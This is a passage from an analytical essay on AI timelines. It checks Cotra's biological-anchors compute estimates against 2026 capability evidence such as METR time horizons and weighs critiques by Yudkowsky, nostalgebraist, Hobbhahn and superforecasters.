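If the models of 2026 were transformative, the requirement with 2020 methods would be no more than about 5e30 FLOP, at the low end of Cotra's range. If they aren't, the requirement is higher than the compute they used. Whether they count as transformative depends on the target, and forecasters have used several very different ones.

The superforecasters defined transformative AI by a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15 percent, and nothing like that has happened. Davidson counts a task as automated if organizations could profitably adapt to having AI do it within a year, whether or not any have. Cotra's 2022 definition requires only that AI can automate AI research, so a model could meet it years before its effects appeared in economic statistics.

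AI abilities are also very uneven. The title of Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) suggests that models are strongest on software work that a computer can check. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reviews evidence that includes a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and AI's continuing trouble with running a business. People who think mostly about code and proofs will naturally judge human-level AI to be nearer than people who think about running a company.

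Cotra raised her own forecast for AI's software abilities within weeks. In January 2026 she guessed that by the end of the year the best models would complete half of the tasks that take a person 24 hours. METR estimated in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could already do this for tasks of about 14.5 hours, a figure it corrected to about 12 in March. Cotra raised her guess to over 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November result, about a working week, lies between her two guesses. She also gave a 10 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026, meaning that a company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by only a quarter. Models still seemed worse than human researchers at judgement and creativity.

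In the same post, Cotra argues that very few jobs take a year in the way that fixing one bug takes an hour. A software project lasting many months is mostly a collection of shorter tasks, which AI managers could divide among AI workers. If so, a model might never need the training on year-long tasks that the long-horizon anchor assumes. She doubts this will work completely, since dividing a six-month project that cleanly might take two months, and a mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year may be an exception. Alexander makes a similar argument from staff turnover. If the average employee leaves an AI company within a year, people with short tenures can still do valuable work there.

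Alexander also says the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because models have long been able to do tasks that take people seconds. He confuses METR's time horizons with the horizon lengths in Cotra's formula, and models' success on week-long software tasks supports the short-horizon anchor.

Forecasters now rely much less on estimates based on the brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute this would require. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

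Suppose AI research became fully automated in 2028, with a training run of 1e27 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency had improved threefold a year, that run would equal 7e30 FLOP in 2020 compute, a little below the short-horizon median. At sixfold a year, it would equal 1.7e33 FLOP, about half the genome median. So people who think the target has already been reached and people who think it is two years away would both put the compute requirement in the lower half of Cotra's range. Someone who expects it in the 2040s could still defend the upper half.

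### Yudkowsky and the route nobody priced

Yudkowsky's 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* rejects the whole method. He expected developers to reach AGI by a route whose compute the forecasters hadn't estimated, after discoveries that don't amount to a steady percentage gain. For example, nobody could build an aeroplane at any price in 1900, but many people could by 1920. He also argued that if existing methods would produce AGI only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so the date should be earlier than Cotra's either way.

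Yudkowsky was right about the direction and partly right about the route. Developers built smaller networks than the brain-sized one in Cotra's estimate, but these networks still learn by gradient descent, and their progress has been smooth enough to measure as effective compute. Alexander sees only one real break in the trends since 2020, the faster growth in time horizons from 2024, and doesn't think it amounts to the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind.

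The objection weakens Cotra's median more than it weakens her compute requirement treated as a bound, which is how Karnofsky defends it. A forecast that gives a 50 percent probability by 2052 has to allow in advance for training routes that need less compute, and hers allowed for them far too little.

### The inputs that did the work

nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's long report mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Given enough decades of exponential growth, a developer can eventually afford anything, including a rerun of evolution.

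He picked the wrong input for the near term. In Cotra's medium-horizon calculation, cheaper hardware supplies less than a third of the growth in effective compute, and higher spending and better algorithms supply the rest. His complaint is fairer for the later decades. Once spending reaches its limit of 1 percent of GDP in the early 2040s, nearly all the growth comes from hardware and algorithms, and algorithmic progress eventually stops at the caps she set.

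His broader point, that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses, has held up very well. He mentioned the algorithmic forecast only briefly, as another number to distrust.

Hobbhahn's criticism was more technical. Cotra used a wide distribution for the compute requirement but fixed values for how fast compute gets cheaper and methods improve. This made her forecast too confident, and she gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the current median. Hobbhahn's own version of the model, made two years later with faster algorithmic progress, had a median of 2036.

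He was right that the rates needed distributions, but these may not have rescued the 2020 forecast. Cotra cited evidence for halving times of 13 to 36 months, while a threefold gain each year means a halving every seven and a half months, and a sixfold gain means one every four and a half. A distribution fitted to her sources would have left most of what happened in its tail, so she would have needed better data or much less trust in the data she had.

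### Those who expected the estimates to prove too low

One Astral Codex Ten reader who distrusted the method expected AI later than Cotra's date rather than sooner. He accepted that AGI would take new paradigms, and was happy to call her date a lower bound. He compared her calculation to predicting fusion power from the date when factories can mass-produce the magnets, even though fusion power may also need things that don't exist yet.

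The superforecasters seem to have thought along similar lines. Cotra's model gave a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070 with their inputs, but when Hadshar's colleagues asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75 percent. They must have believed either that training would need much more compute than Cotra thought or that compute wasn't the main obstacle. (Their demanding definition, 15 percent growth, explains some of the difference. They gave AGI by the same date 13 percent.)

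This view has become less plausible since 2022, because models trained with at most a few times 1e26 FLOP now do much of what Cotra expected from far larger ones. It would become more plausible again if models kept improving at work that can be checked but stayed poor at running businesses or choosing research directions.

A high requirement would also be hard to meet by spending alone. Crox estimates that energy supply becomes a serious constraint at around 1e29 physical FLOP, data at 1e30, and communication within data centres at 1e31. With 2026 methods, and assuming the sixfold rate, a run of 1e29 FLOP is equivalent to about 5e33 in 2020 compute. That would exceed the genome median but be six times too small for the medium-horizon median and some 20,000 times too small for the long-horizon one. If the requirement is that high, developers will have to close most of the gap with better methods.
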